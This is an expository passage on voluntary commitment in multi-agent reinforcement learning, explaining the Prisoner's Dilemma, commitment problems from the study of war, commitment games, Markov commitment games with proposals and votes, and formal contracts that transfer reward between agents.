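# Voluntary commitment in multi-agent reinforcement learning

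## Why self-interested learners fail to cooperate

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents do this at once in one environment, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do. Sometimes all the agents gain from the same outcome, as when two robots carry a table, and sometimes one agent's gain is the other's loss, as in chess. Much of what people and firms do together falls between these cases, in mixed-motive games, where the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that has to cross several lanes of busy traffic. A driver in the next lane may be willing to make room, but only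 if the first car commits to moving on instead of staying in that lane.

Voluntary commitment is one way to address the failure of self-interested learners to cooperate. Each of these learners trains to maximise its own expected return and gives no weight to anyone else's. A commitment is a restriction on an agent's own later actions that the agent cannot undo once it is in force, and it is voluntary if it takes effect only with the agent's consent. A very small game is the easiest way to see why such agents would need to bind themselves.

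### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Two suspects in separate cells each choose either to stay silent (cooperate) or to testify against the other (defect). *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) uses the payoffs below, which one can read as years in prison with a minus sign. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
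| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting gives a payoff of 0 and cooperating gives −1. If the other player defects, defecting gives −2 and cooperating gives −3. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, so a player doesn't need to guess what the other will do. One action *strictly dominates* another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the other players choose, so defection strictly dominates cooperation here. An action *weakly dominates* another if it never gives a lower payoff and gives a higher one in at least one case. If a lone cooperator got −2 instead of −3, defection would dominate only weakly, because both actions would give −2 against a defector.

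A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing its own while the others keep theirs. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium because a player who cooperates alone falls from −2 to −3. The other three outcomes are not, because in each of them at least one player is cooperating and could gain 1 by defecting.

When players move in turn, a Nash equilibrium can include a plan that would be a poor choice at a point play never reaches. Game theorists therefore use a stricter notion, *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, which requires every player's plan to be a best reply at every point where that player might have to move. Suppose the row player moves first, and the column player plans to defect after defection and to cooperate one time in four after cooperation. The row player defects, because defecting brings −2 and cooperating would bring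 −2.5 on average. Neither player can gain by changing plans, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if the row player had cooperated, the column player would have expected −0.25 from this plan and could have got 0 by always defecting. Subgame perfection therefore rules the plan out. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, the column player always defects and the row player, foreseeing this, defects too.

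A *Pareto improvement* makes at least one player better off and none worse off. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement, since it raises each player's return from −2 to −1. *Social welfare* is the sum of all the players' returns, which is −2 under mutual cooperation, −3 when one player exploits the other, and −4 under mutual defection. An outcome that allows no Pareto improvement can still have lower social welfare than another. For example, when one player defects and the other cooperates, any change would hurt the defector, but social welfare is lower than under mutual cooperation. A *social dilemma* is a mixed-motive game in which each player's own incentive leads to an outcome worse for all than mutual cooperation.

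*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026), a benchmark for agents built on language models, uses the same game with 3 added to every payoff, which doesn't change anyone's choice. It describes cooperating as giving up 1 unit so that the other player receives 2.

### How learners arrive at defection

Learning agents do not reason about dominance. They end up defecting all the same, and the mechanics are worth following.

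The usual setting is a *Markov game*, which has many steps. At each step, the agents observe the current state and each choose an action. Only the current state and these actions determine each agent's reward and the probabilities of the next state. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a Markov game with one state. Zhu and colleagues also built a longer game, in which two agents start at opposite ends of a row of four cells and move for sixteen steps. Each cell that an agent advances towards the other's starting point adds 1 to its own reward per step and subtracts 2 from the other's. Each agent therefore receives 0 per step if both stay where they started, but −3 per step once both have crossed to the far end.

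A *policy* is an agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The *return* is the sum of the rewards the agent collects from some step onwards, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1 per step. A *policy gradient* is the direction of change in the policy's parameters that raises the expected return fastest. In practice, the agent repeatedly plays many rounds, then makes actions that preceded high returns slightly more probable and those that preceded low returns slightly less probable.

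For the Prisoner's Dilemma one can write the whole thing down. Let *p* be the probability that an agent cooperates and *q* the probability that the other does. Weighting the four payoffs by their probabilities and collecting terms gives the agent's expected return:

V = −2 − p + 2q

The agent controls only *p*, and the slope of V with respect to *p* is −1 for every *q*. Apart from sampling noise, every policy-gradient step therefore lowers the agent's probability of cooperating. The term that could help the agent, 2*q*, depends on the other agent, whose gradient pushes *q* down for the same reason. If both probabilities start at one half, each agent expects −1.5. If each agent then lowers its probability by 0.1, it gains 0.1 from its own change and loses 0.2 from the other's, so both expect −1.6. Each agent's update improves its policy given what the other was doing, but together the updates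 lower both agents' expected returns until they reach −2.

Zhu and colleagues trained the two agents independently in this experiment, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient method that keeps each update small. On average over ten random seeds, the pair settled on mutual defection after only a few of the 10,000 training iterations. Independent PPO did not find the cooperative policy in the four-cell game either. Neither result is surprising. Tewolde and colleagues take the older literature on multi-agent learning to show that independent learning tends towards defection in single-shot dilemmas, and the recent language models they tested, large and small, also defected when nothing was added to the game.

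*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that more capable learners won't necessarily cooperate better, even though cooperation is useful, because bargaining and cooperating well is a skill distinct from competence at navigating an environment. It cites wars between intelligent people as evidence. The formula above shows this more clearly for the one-shot dilemma, where learners that are better at following their own gradients only reach −2 sooner.

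Self-interested learners often also face a *non-stationary* environment, one whose rules change as they learn. An independent learner treats the other agents as part of its environment, and single-agent methods assume that the environment follows fixed rules, but the other agents are learning too. If the other agent cooperates nine times in ten, defection is worth −0.2. Once it cooperates only one time in ten, defection is worth −1.8, and an agent still relying on its earlier estimate is badly wrong. Zhu and colleagues reduce the problem by having each agent estimate the value of joint actions instead of its own action alone, because the reward for a given joint action in a given state stays the same even as the agents' policies change.

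Non-stationarity does not explain defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, however. Defection is worth 1 more than cooperation at every value of *q*, so changes in *q* alter the value estimates but not which action is better. An agent that knew the payoff table would defect too. Better value estimates therefore do not remove the incentive to defect on their own, though they may well matter in games where the best action depends on what the others are doing, and they matter for learning which agreements to accept.

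### Missing information and missing credibility

Political scientists met the same puzzle in the study of war. Fighting destroys things that the parties could have divided between them, so there should be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argued that rational states fail to reach one for essentially two reasons. They may have private information about their strength or resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it to get a better deal. Or they may know all they need to know about each other but be unable to trust one another to keep the bargain, which is a *commitment problem*. Fearon also considered a third explanation, that the thing in dispute cannot be divided, but found it less compelling. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, later argued that this case is also a commitment problem, because even then there are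 agreements that all the belligerents prefer to fighting, but they cannot commit themselves to abide by them.

Lack of information and lack of credibility call for different remedies. Communication can help agents who lack information, although those with conflicting interests may use it to deceive. When agents lack credibility, learning more about each other may not help and may even make things worse. In Powell's example, as Britain grew more certain of Hitler's aims in 1939, it grew more certain that it would not accommodate him. Real cases often mix the two problems, and Dafoe and colleagues point out that a solution to one can sometimes substitute for a solution to the other. The Prisoner's Dilemma is useful because both players know every payoff, which isolates the credibility problem.

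If the players can talk before they choose, one of them may promise to cooperate. The promise is *cheap talk*, communication that binds nobody and leaves the payoff table unchanged. A listener who believes the promise expects 0 from defecting and −1 from cooperating, while one who doesn't expects −2 and −3. The listener therefore defects either way, and so does the speaker, because the promise hasn't changed the speaker's payoffs either. Since no message affects what anybody does, a player who intends to defect can promise cooperation as readily as anyone else. Agents have no reason to respond to talk at equilibrium, but whether trained agents do so anyway is an empirical question.

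A small change in the payoffs would make talk useful. If a lone defector received −1.5 instead of 0, cooperating would be the best reply to cooperation (−1 against −1.5), while defecting would remain the best reply to defection. The game would then be a *stag hunt*, in which each player is willing to cooperate if it expects the other to. A promise to cooperate gives the listener a reason to cooperate and the speaker a reason to keep the promise. Fearon thought that communication would easily resolve such a problem, at least between a small number of states. Whether talk helps agents cooperate therefore depends largely on which of the two games they are playing.

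A binding promise can help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, depending on its form. If one player binds itself to cooperate no matter what, the other will defect to get 0 instead of −1, leaving the committed player with −3. If the player instead binds itself to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other gets −1 for cooperating and −2 for defecting, so it cooperates. This is a *conditional commitment*, and Dafoe and colleagues observe that one player's conditional commitment is enough to resolve the dilemma. They also give the example of the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, in which US states pledge their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote on condition that enough other states do the same. Such arrangements need a *commitment device*, which is whatever enforces the commitment, such as a court, a penalty, a program or the environment itself.

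Repeating the game can partly substitute for commitment, because a player who defects today may be punished tomorrow. This does not work in Fearon's example of two gunslingers, who would each rather live in peace than fight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot, and neither has to fear later retaliation, because the victim would be dead.

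Fearon also shows that the problem varies in severity. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1, war costs each of them 0.1, and whichever attacks first wins with probability 0.7. Each state can then expect 0.6 from a surprise attack, so it will keep the peace only for a share of at least 0.6, and they cannot both have that much. Yet both would prefer an even split to a war in which they attack simultaneously at even odds, which is worth 0.4 to each. If the first attacker's probability of winning were only 0.55, each would settle for 0.45, and a narrow range of divisions would hold without enforcement. Fearon doubted that states often face the extreme case, in which no division keeps the peace. He thought it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the range of workable bargains than that they eliminate it. The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is the extreme case, so results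 obtained in it may overstate how much agents need binding commitments elsewhere.

Agents that can make credible commitments must still agree on what to commit to. Two players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma might make a binding agreement to cooperate throughout, for −1 each per round. They might instead agree that the row player may defect in one round out of four while the column player always cooperates, which gives the row player an average of −0.75 and the column player −1.5. Both players do better under either agreement, or under the second with the roles reversed, than the −2 each gets with no agreement, but they rank the agreements differently. In Powell's simplest model of bargaining before a war, the side that makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer concedes just enough to make the other indifferent to fighting and keeps the whole gain from avoiding war. Agents that can bind themselves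 may therefore still disagree over terms, and their negotiations can stall.

Researchers disagree about whether agents should make binding agreements and what those agreements should bind. In the Markov commitment game of Zhu and colleagues, agents bind their actions: they propose what they will do, vote on the joint proposal, and must carry it out only if all accept. Other researchers leave actions free and bind payments through *formal contracts*, which transfer reward between the agents who sign them, or let agents delegate their choices to a *mediator*, a third party that acts for those who agree to it. Others do without binding agreements and look for cooperation in repetition, reputation, or the way the agents learn.

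## The case for binding actions by mutual consent

One answer to the commitment problem is to let agents bind their own actions, provided that every agent a plan would bind has accepted it. Zhu and colleagues argue for this approach in reinforcement learning, with agents that stay self-interested and rewards that stay unchanged. They object to contracts that transfer reward because these alter agents' incentives directly, which may not be feasible in practice. They object to mediators because these require an altruistic third party, who may achieve little where collective and individual interests conflict sharply. In their view, agents that can reject any plan that would leave them worse off need only a mechanism that makes them carry out the plans they have all accepted.

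The theory behind this position is older than the learning methods, and it begins with commitments that need nobody else's consent.

### Giving up one's own options

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a player can gain by restricting its own choices. The restriction changes what the other players expect that player to do, and therefore what they do. A general who burns the bridge behind his troops can no longer retreat, and an enemy who knows this may decide not to attack.

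*Learning to Commit in Repeated Games* (Airiau and Sen, 2006) discusses a game that shows this effect, taken from a catalogue of two-player conflicts by the political scientist Steven Brams. The payoffs are each player's ranking of the four outcomes, with 4 the best and the row player's payoff listed first.

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | 2, 3 | 4, 1 |
| **Row plays B** | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |

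A is strictly dominant for the row player, which means it is better whatever the column player does. The column player's best reply to A is A, so independent players get 2 and 3. If the row player first binds itself to B, the column player's best reply becomes B, and they get 3 and 4, which is better for both.

*Commitment games* (Renou, 2009) studies such moves in general, using two-stage games. Each player first commits to a subset of its strategies, and then they play the game restricted to those subsets. These commitments are unconditional, since each one holds no matter what the others have committed to.

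In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is not enough. Any player who can still defect in the second stage will defect, so both players cooperate only if both have ruled out defection. But each would rather keep the option and exploit the other, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium outcome.

Repetition changes this because a strategy for a repeated game can react to what the other player did earlier, so a player who commits to a set of such strategies can build conditions into an "unconditional" commitment. Renou shows that the power to commit can lead to efficient outcomes in Prisoner's Dilemmas with a fixed number of rounds. *Unilateral commitment in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1998) similarly shows that if enough rounds follow the commitment stage, there is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which both players commit and then cooperate in every round.

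In *Bilateral Commitment*, Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2006) consider two players who can each commit to a set of actions but cannot sign binding agreements with each other. The players can reach a wide range of outcomes, but these are "generically inefficient", so outside special cases some Pareto improvement remains. Letting the players commit step by step does not widen the range.

One-sided commitment can also help one player at the other's expense. Airiau and Sen give this example from the same catalogue, where it is Game 50:

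| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | 2, 4 | 4, 3 |
| **Row plays B** | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |

When the players act independently, the row player gets 2 and the column player gets 4. If the row player binds itself to B, the column player does best to play B as well, and they get 3 and 2. The row player gains 1, and the column player loses 2 without having any say in the commitment.

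### Making one commitment depend on another

A conditional commitment to cooperate protects the player who makes it from exploitation. But when both players can make such commitments, the commitments may be circular, because the row player's action depends on the column player's commitment, which depends in turn on the row player's.

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives a model that avoids this circularity. Each player picks a commitment device from a fixed list, and each device specifies an action for every device the other player might have picked. The Prisoner's Dilemma needs only one device, which cooperates if the other player has picked the same device and defects otherwise. If both players pick it, each gets −1. If only one does, the device defects, the other player defects because that is dominant, and each gets −2. A player is therefore never worse off for picking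 the device, and is better off whenever the other player has picked it too.

A *folk theorem* is a result that a wide range of payoffs can occur in equilibrium. Kalai and colleagues prove one for two-player games. They construct a single commitment game whose equilibria include every payoff pair that is feasible and individually rational in the original game. A payoff pair is *feasible* if the players can reach it on average by mixing the outcomes in the payoff table. It is *individually rational* if each player gets at least as much as it could secure against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that minimum is −2. The commitments are voluntary in that each player can still play the original game without committing.

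Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both qualify. If the players have a shared lottery, so does a deal in which a coin toss decides between mutual cooperation and the row player cooperating alone. That deal gives the row player −2 on average and the column player −0.5. The theorem shows that conditional commitment can support almost any outcome, good or bad, but it gives no reason to expect a good one.

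These commitments are also voluntary only in a rather weak sense. In Game 50, the row player can pick a device that plays A if the column player has bound itself to B, and plays B otherwise. The column player is free to refuse, but with this device in place it gets at most 2 by refusing and 3 by binding itself, so it binds itself. If neither player could commit, the column player would get 4.

Another difficulty is that the devices have to recognise each other. In the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz's version, each player submits a program that can read the other's. It is an equilibrium for both players to submit the same program, one that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. But such a program would defect against a rival that behaved identically and differed only by a comment in the code. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*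 (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) mentions a similar criticism by Peters and Szentes, and builds on later work that makes the programs more tolerant. Zhu and colleagues object to the disclosure itself, since agents may be unable or unwilling to show others their strategies or source code. They add that commitments about commitments can be endlessly long and therefore hard to reason about.

Kalai and colleagues also assume that the players have no private information. Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, extends the result to players who do, but adds the condition that the payoffs be *incentive compatible*, meaning that no player could gain by acting as though its private information were different. In some bargaining problems, no efficient outcome meets this condition.

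DiGiovanni and Clifton remove the condition by letting players commit to what they will reveal as well as to what they will do. In their example, one country offers another a division of territory, and they fight if the other refuses. Only the second country knows whether its army is strong and which of two places is its weak point. If the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it offers too little to satisfy a strong opponent, which then fights. Inspectors could confirm the army's strength, but they would also discover the weak point, and the first country would then attack there. A strong country therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the two countries go to war.

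A conditional commitment lets a country admit inspectors only if the other country has committed to an acceptable division and to not exploiting a weak point the inspectors might see. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that with such commitments players can reach, in equilibrium, any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it could expect if the others withheld their information and punished it. They present this as an upper limit on cooperation between extremely transparent agents and did not think that existing systems had the abilities it requires.

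### Agents that learn to commit

None of these theorems explains how an agent would come to make good commitments. Airiau and Sen studied this using a protocol for repeated two-player games. At the start of each round, each player may offer to commit to an action. If only one does, the other sees that action and responds to it. If both do, a random draw decides whose commitment counts, and if neither does, they choose simultaneously as usual. Each player sees both players' actions but only its own payoffs. Since an offer to commit is one more action, an ordinary learning algorithm can handle it.

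Experiments with the protocol covered all 57 games in Brams's catalogue, which contains every two-action game with strict rankings in which the players cannot both have their best outcome. The results are averages over 40 runs of 10,000 rounds each. In five games, the option to commit led the learners to an outcome that was better for both. In nine others, it led to a different outcome that was neither better for both nor worse for both. With the option, the learners failed to reach a Pareto-optimal outcome in only two games, Game 50 and the Prisoner's Dilemma.

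The protocol also did well in randomly generated games with three, five or seven actions per player. For each outcome, Airiau and Sen measured the share of payoffs sustainable in repeated play that would have been better for both players. The share was at most 10% with commitment and about three times as large without it.

Commitment fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it binds only one player. Airiau and Sen assumed that a player who sees a commitment makes its best immediate reply, and the best reply to a committed cooperator is to defect. If both players offered to cooperate, the draw would commit one of them and the other would defect, for an average of −1.5 each in the payoffs used here. Airiau and Sen treat this as an equilibrium that improves on mutual defection. Under their own rules it does not seem to be an equilibrium, because a player who stopped offering would always be the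 one to defect and would get 0. They concluded that agents need to look beyond the best immediate reply. Another solution is to make the commitment depend on both players.

Hughes, Anthony and colleagues (2020) took that approach in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*. In a zero-sum game the payoffs always add up to the same total, so no outcome is better for everyone than another. With three players, though, two can gain by allying against the third, and each ally may be tempted to cheat. Hughes and colleagues use small symmetric games to show formally that forming an alliance can be a social dilemma.

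They also built a toy model of economic competition in which each player starts with chips of its own colour. On its turn, a player either discards one of these chips or gives it to another player. When nobody has chips of their own colour left, the player with the most chips gets a payoff of 1, and players who tie share it. Suppose there are three players with one chip each, and the third discards its chip. If the other two give each other their chips, they tie and get 1/2 each. If both discard, all three tie and get 1/3 each. If only one gives, the recipient gets 1 and the giver gets nothing. Each is therefore better off discarding whatever the other does, and the two potential allies face a Prisoner's Dilemma.

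Independent reinforcement learners failed to form alliances in these games. Hughes and colleagues then let the players offer contracts to one another. Each offer names a partner and specifies an action for both players. If two players make identical offers, the contract binds both. With contracts, the learners learned to form alliances and keep to them, at the expense of the player left out. They still maximised their own payoffs from the original game, as the case for binding actions requires.

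### The Markov commitment game

Zhu and colleagues extend the idea to games with many steps and any number of agents, and separate the proposal of a plan from its acceptance. They define a Markov commitment game as

MCG = (N, S, T, (Mᵢ, Cᵢ, Aᵢ, Rᵢ) for each agent i in N, γ)

The elements of an ordinary Markov game are all here: the agents N, the states S, the rule T for moving between states, each agent's actions Aᵢ and rewards Rᵢ, and the discount factor γ. The additions are Mᵢ, the set of proposals that agent i can make, which is the same as its set of actions, and Cᵢ = {0, 1}, its possible votes. Each step has three stages:

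1. Every agent observes the state and proposes an action mᵢ for itself. The proposals together form the joint proposal m.
2. Every agent observes m and votes, with cᵢ = 1 to accept and cᵢ = 0 to refuse.
3. If all the agents have accepted, each carries out its proposed action. If even one has refused, each chooses an action aᵢ independently.

Each agent then receives its reward, the state changes, and the next step begins with new proposals. The environment itself is the commitment device.

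An agent accordingly has three policies to learn. Its proposal policy takes in the state and gives the probability of each proposal, while its commitment policy takes in the state and the joint proposal and gives the probability of accepting. Its action policy governs what it does without an agreement. Let z be 1 if every agent accepts and 0 otherwise, and let Qᵢ(s, x) be agent i's expected return if the agents take joint action x in state s and then follow their policies. The agent's expected return is

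Vᵢ(s) = E[z·Qᵢ(s, m) + (1 − z)·Qᵢ(s, a)]

where the average runs over the proposals m, the votes, and the independent actions a. The agent maximises this and nothing else.

The action policy takes in the state but not the proposals. If a plan fails, an agent acts the same way in that state whichever plan it was, so it cannot punish a particular refusal. An agent also discloses very little, because the others see what it would do in the current state but not its plans for other states or its rule for voting.

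The protocol of Hughes and colleagues has no separate vote, because making an offer counts as consenting to it. Zhu and colleagues describe this earlier protocol as requiring all agents to propose the same joint plan. That is accurate for two players, but in larger games the contracts bind pairs, so two agents can go ahead without a third. In a Markov commitment game, by contrast, one refusal cancels the plan for everybody.

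The rules also differ in how likely untrained agents are to reach a good agreement by chance. Suppose two agents with k actions each choose everything at random. Under the matching rule, if we ignore the choice of partner, both name a particular plan with probability 1/k⁴, because each must pick it from k² plans. In the Markov commitment game, their proposals form that plan with probability 1/k², and both accept it with probability 1/4. With two actions the chance of agreement is 1/16 under either rule, but with five it is 1/625 under the matching rule and 1/100 in the Markov commitment game. However, an agent in that game can offer to cooperate but cannot propose that the other agent cooperate. If it wants a better offer, it can only refuse and wait for the next step.

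### Solving the Prisoner's Dilemma with a vote

The game has one state and one round, so it is small enough to solve backwards from the last stage. If the vote fails, the players are in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, where both defect and get −2. Both players can foresee this no-agreement outcome when they vote.

| Joint proposal (row, column) | Payoffs if both accept | Payoffs if either refuses | Who refuses |
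|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | −1, −1 | −2, −2 | Nobody |
| D, C | 0, −3 | −2, −2 | Column |
| C, D | −3, 0 | −2, −2 | Row |
| D, D | −2, −2 | −2, −2 | Makes no difference |

After (C, C), if the other player accepts, a player gets −1 by accepting and −2 by refusing. If the other player refuses, the player's own vote changes nothing, so accepting weakly dominates refusing. After (D, C), the column player would get −3 under the agreement and −2 without it, so refusing weakly dominates accepting.

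With the votes settled in this way, a player who proposes D always gets −2. A player who proposes C gets −1 if the other also proposes C and −2 otherwise, so proposing C weakly dominates proposing D. Kalai and colleagues' device produces the same payoffs, but here neither player has to read the other's program.

Zhu and colleagues prove the result by giving both players the same strategy and checking every deterministic departure from it. In their presentation of the work, the strategy has three rules: propose cooperation, accept if and only if the other player proposes cooperation, and defect if there is no agreement. Two players who follow these rules get −1 each. A player who proposes D instead is refused and gets −2, or −3 if it then cooperates. A player who refuses (C, C) gets the same −2 or −3. A player who changes only what it would do without an agreement still gets −1, because the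 players do reach an agreement. Checking deterministic departures is sufficient because a random mixture of strategies cannot do better on average than the best strategy in the mixture. The equilibrium is also Pareto-optimal, since no other outcome in the table makes one player better off without hurting the other.

Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose both players propose D, refuse every plan, and defect. A player who starts accepting plans changes nothing, because the other still refuses, and a player who cooperates after the failed vote lowers their own payoff to −3. Subgame perfection does not rule out this equilibrium. Even if (C, C) were proposed, refusing it would be a best reply to a player who would refuse it anyway. To exclude mutual defection, one must also assume that players avoid weakly dominated choices.

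That assumption matters for learners that follow gradients. Let *p* be the probability that an agent proposes cooperation and *q* the probability that the other does. With the votes settled as above, the agent's expected return is

V = −2 + pq

The slope with respect to *p* is now *q*, compared with −1 in the game without commitments. The agent no longer has a reason to move away from cooperation, but it has almost no reason to move towards it if the other agent hardly ever proposes it. Voting is also unsettled early in training. If both agents accept at random half the time, a quarter of all plans go through regardless of their content, and an agent gains 0.25 on average by proposing defection instead of cooperation. The agents have to vote more selectively before either gains by proposing cooperation. Differentiable commitment learning, the training method that Zhu and colleagues propose,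 includes an optional term meant to steer proposals towards plans that benefit everyone.

### Plans that somebody will refuse

An agent that votes in its own interest accepts a joint proposal m only if

Qᵢ(s, m) ≥ E[Qᵢ(s, a)]

where the average on the right runs over what the agents would do independently. This has to hold for every agent. The rule protects each agent from a plan that would leave it worse off than no agreement, but it also blocks any plan that would benefit most agents a great deal and cost one of them a little.

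An agreement that covers several steps can sometimes work where one-step agreements fail. Zhu and colleagues construct a repeated game in which each player either takes or gives way. If one takes while the other gives way, the taker gets 2 and the other gets −1. If both take or both give way, each gets 0. Taking is dominant, so without an agreement both get 0, and any one-step plan that gives one player more gives the other −1. The players could take turns, but a plan that binds them for only one step cannot guarantee that the favour will be returned. In the last step, nobody will agree to give way. A player asked to give way in the step before would therefore get nothing in return and refuses too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier step.

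If the players can bind themselves for two steps at once, each can give way once and take once, earning a total of 1. With discounting, the player who gives way first gets −1 + 2γ, which is positive if γ is above one half. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues added commitments over several steps to their method, and their agents learned to alternate.

Longer plans do not always help, however. In Game 50, independent players get 2 and 4. If the row player played A and the column player played B, they would get 4 and 3, a higher total, but the column player would refuse. The row player cannot threaten to play B in response, as it could with a device of the kind that Kalai and colleagues describe, because after a failed vote it is free to act and A is better for it. Taking turns does not help either, because the column player already has its best possible payoff and any other plan, however long,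 would lower it. The row player would gain 2 from the change and the column player would lose only 1, but an agreement that binds only actions gives the row player no way to compensate the column player. Critics of such agreements raise the same difficulty with Cleanup, a game in which some agents have to do unrewarded cleaning so that others can harvest.

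## The case for binding payments or a mediator

Game 50 has a simple remedy if we read its payoffs as money instead of rankings. Suppose the row player binds itself to pay the column player 1.5 whenever the column player plays B. The column player then gets 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 from B and 4 from A, so it switches to B, and both players end up 0.5 better off. The payment makes B worth more to the column player but leaves it free to play either action.

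### Contracts that move reward

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, brought this idea from economics into reinforcement learning. A formal contract θ lists a transfer θᵢ(s, a) for every agent i, which depends on the state s and the joint action a. While the contract is in force, agent i receives

Rᵢ(s, a) + θᵢ(s, a), where the transfers θᵢ(s, a) add up to zero

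so whatever one agent gains from the contract, others pay. One agent proposes a contract, and any other agent can veto it. After a veto the agents play the original game. After an agreement they still choose their actions freely, but they cannot escape the payments.

Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with a contract under which a lone defector pays 1.5 to the cooperator:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
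|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| **Defect** | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

Cooperation is now better by 0.5 whatever the other player does. Any payment τ above 1, which is what a player gains by defecting in the original game, makes cooperation better in both cases. Facing a cooperator, a player gets −1 by cooperating and −τ by defecting. Facing a defector, it gets −3 + τ by cooperating and −2 by defecting. Social welfare is unchanged in every cell because the contract only moves reward between the players, and nobody pays anything if both cooperate.

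The contract also changes what a gradient learner experiences. With *p* and *q* again the two probabilities of cooperating, an agent under this contract expects

V = −2 + (τ − 1)p + (2 − τ)q

The slope with respect to *p* is τ − 1, or 0.5 for a payment of τ = 1.5. Unlike in the Markov commitment game, it does not depend on *q*, so once a contract is in force, each agent learns to cooperate even if the other is still defecting. But the agents must first agree to the contract, which is harder to learn.

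The same device works in larger groups. In a public goods game, each of three agents can keep one unit or contribute it to a pool, which doubles in value and is split equally among the three. A contributor gets back only 2/3 of its unit, so it loses 1/3 by contributing. If every agent that keeps its unit must pay the other two a total of more than 1/3, contributing becomes the dominant strategy.

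### Why every equilibrium is efficient

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that, if the agents can fully observe the game and have a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts maximizes social welfare. This result is much stronger than the folk theorem of Kalai and colleagues, in which good and bad outcomes are both equilibria.

We reason backwards from the vote. Let W be the highest social welfare the agents can achieve together, and let dⱼ be agent j's expected payoff if somebody vetoes the contract.

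1. Each agent other than the proposer accepts a contract that gives it more than dⱼ and vetoes one that gives it less.
2. Since transfers add up to zero, the agents' returns under any contract add up to the social welfare of what they do, which is at most W. Each of the others gets at least dⱼ, so the proposer can get at most W minus the sum of the others' dⱼ.
3. The proposer can come as close to this limit as it likes. It picks a joint plan that achieves W and writes a contract that fines any agent for departing from the plan, by more than the agent could gain, and gives the fine to the others. It also adds fixed payments that leave each of the others slightly better off than after a veto. They accept, and then everyone follows the plan because departing from it does not pay.
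4. The proposer therefore never settles for less than the limit in equilibrium, and it can reach the limit only if social welfare is W.

The proposer is efficient out of self-interest, because it keeps whatever the others do not need to be paid.

Most of the assumptions are in the third step. The contract must be able to detect that an agent has departed from the plan and identify which agent it was. Suppose two agents were both supposed to clean a river, but the river is still dirty and nobody saw who stayed away. A court could fine both, but a contract whose transfers add up to zero cannot make every agent pay, because somebody has to receive the money. The fines must also be large enough to deter departures, so the agents must be able to pay them.

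The first step is safe with two agents, because only one agent votes and its vote decides the outcome. With three or more, the step requires a further assumption, because agents that expect one another to refuse may all refuse an agreement that would benefit them, as in the Markov commitment game. It is enough to assume that the agents vote one after another, or that they never cast a weakly dominated vote.

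A "rich enough" set of contracts can also be enormous. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) objects that a strategy which pays for individual actions has to include a transfer for every joint action in every state. Eight agents with five actions each have 390,625 joint actions in a single state. The paper discusses an alternative in which an agent takes a stake in another's future rewards, which requires no list of actions. If each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma gives the other a share *s* of its reward, cooperating reduces what a player keeps of its own reward by 1 − *s* and increases what it receives from the other's by 2*s*, so cooperation is dominant if *s* is above one third.

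Most practical contract sets will be smaller than the theorem requires. For these sets, Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024) show in the later journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, that richer sets of contracts lead to higher welfare in general, even if agents observe the game only partially. Larger sets also take longer to explore, so the designer has to weigh higher welfare against longer exploration.

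### Learning what a contract is worth

An agent can judge a contract only if it knows how everyone will act under it, which no agent knows early in training. Suppose two learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma have settled on defection and then try the contract with a payment of 1.5. If both keep defecting, each still gets −2, so the contract looks worthless. They would have to keep it in force long enough to learn to cooperate, but they have no reason to accept it until they have learned to cooperate under it.

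The training method of Christoffersen and colleagues, *Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning* (MOCA), deals with this by training agents in two phases. In the first phase, it draws contracts at random and trains the agents to act under each one. Each agent's policy takes the contract as an input, much as a policy in multi-objective reinforcement learning takes the weights on several goals. In the second phase, the agents keep these policies fixed and learn which contracts to propose and accept. By then, an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma would have learned that a payment of 0.5 leads to a payoff of −2 and a payment of 1.5 leads to a payoff of −1.

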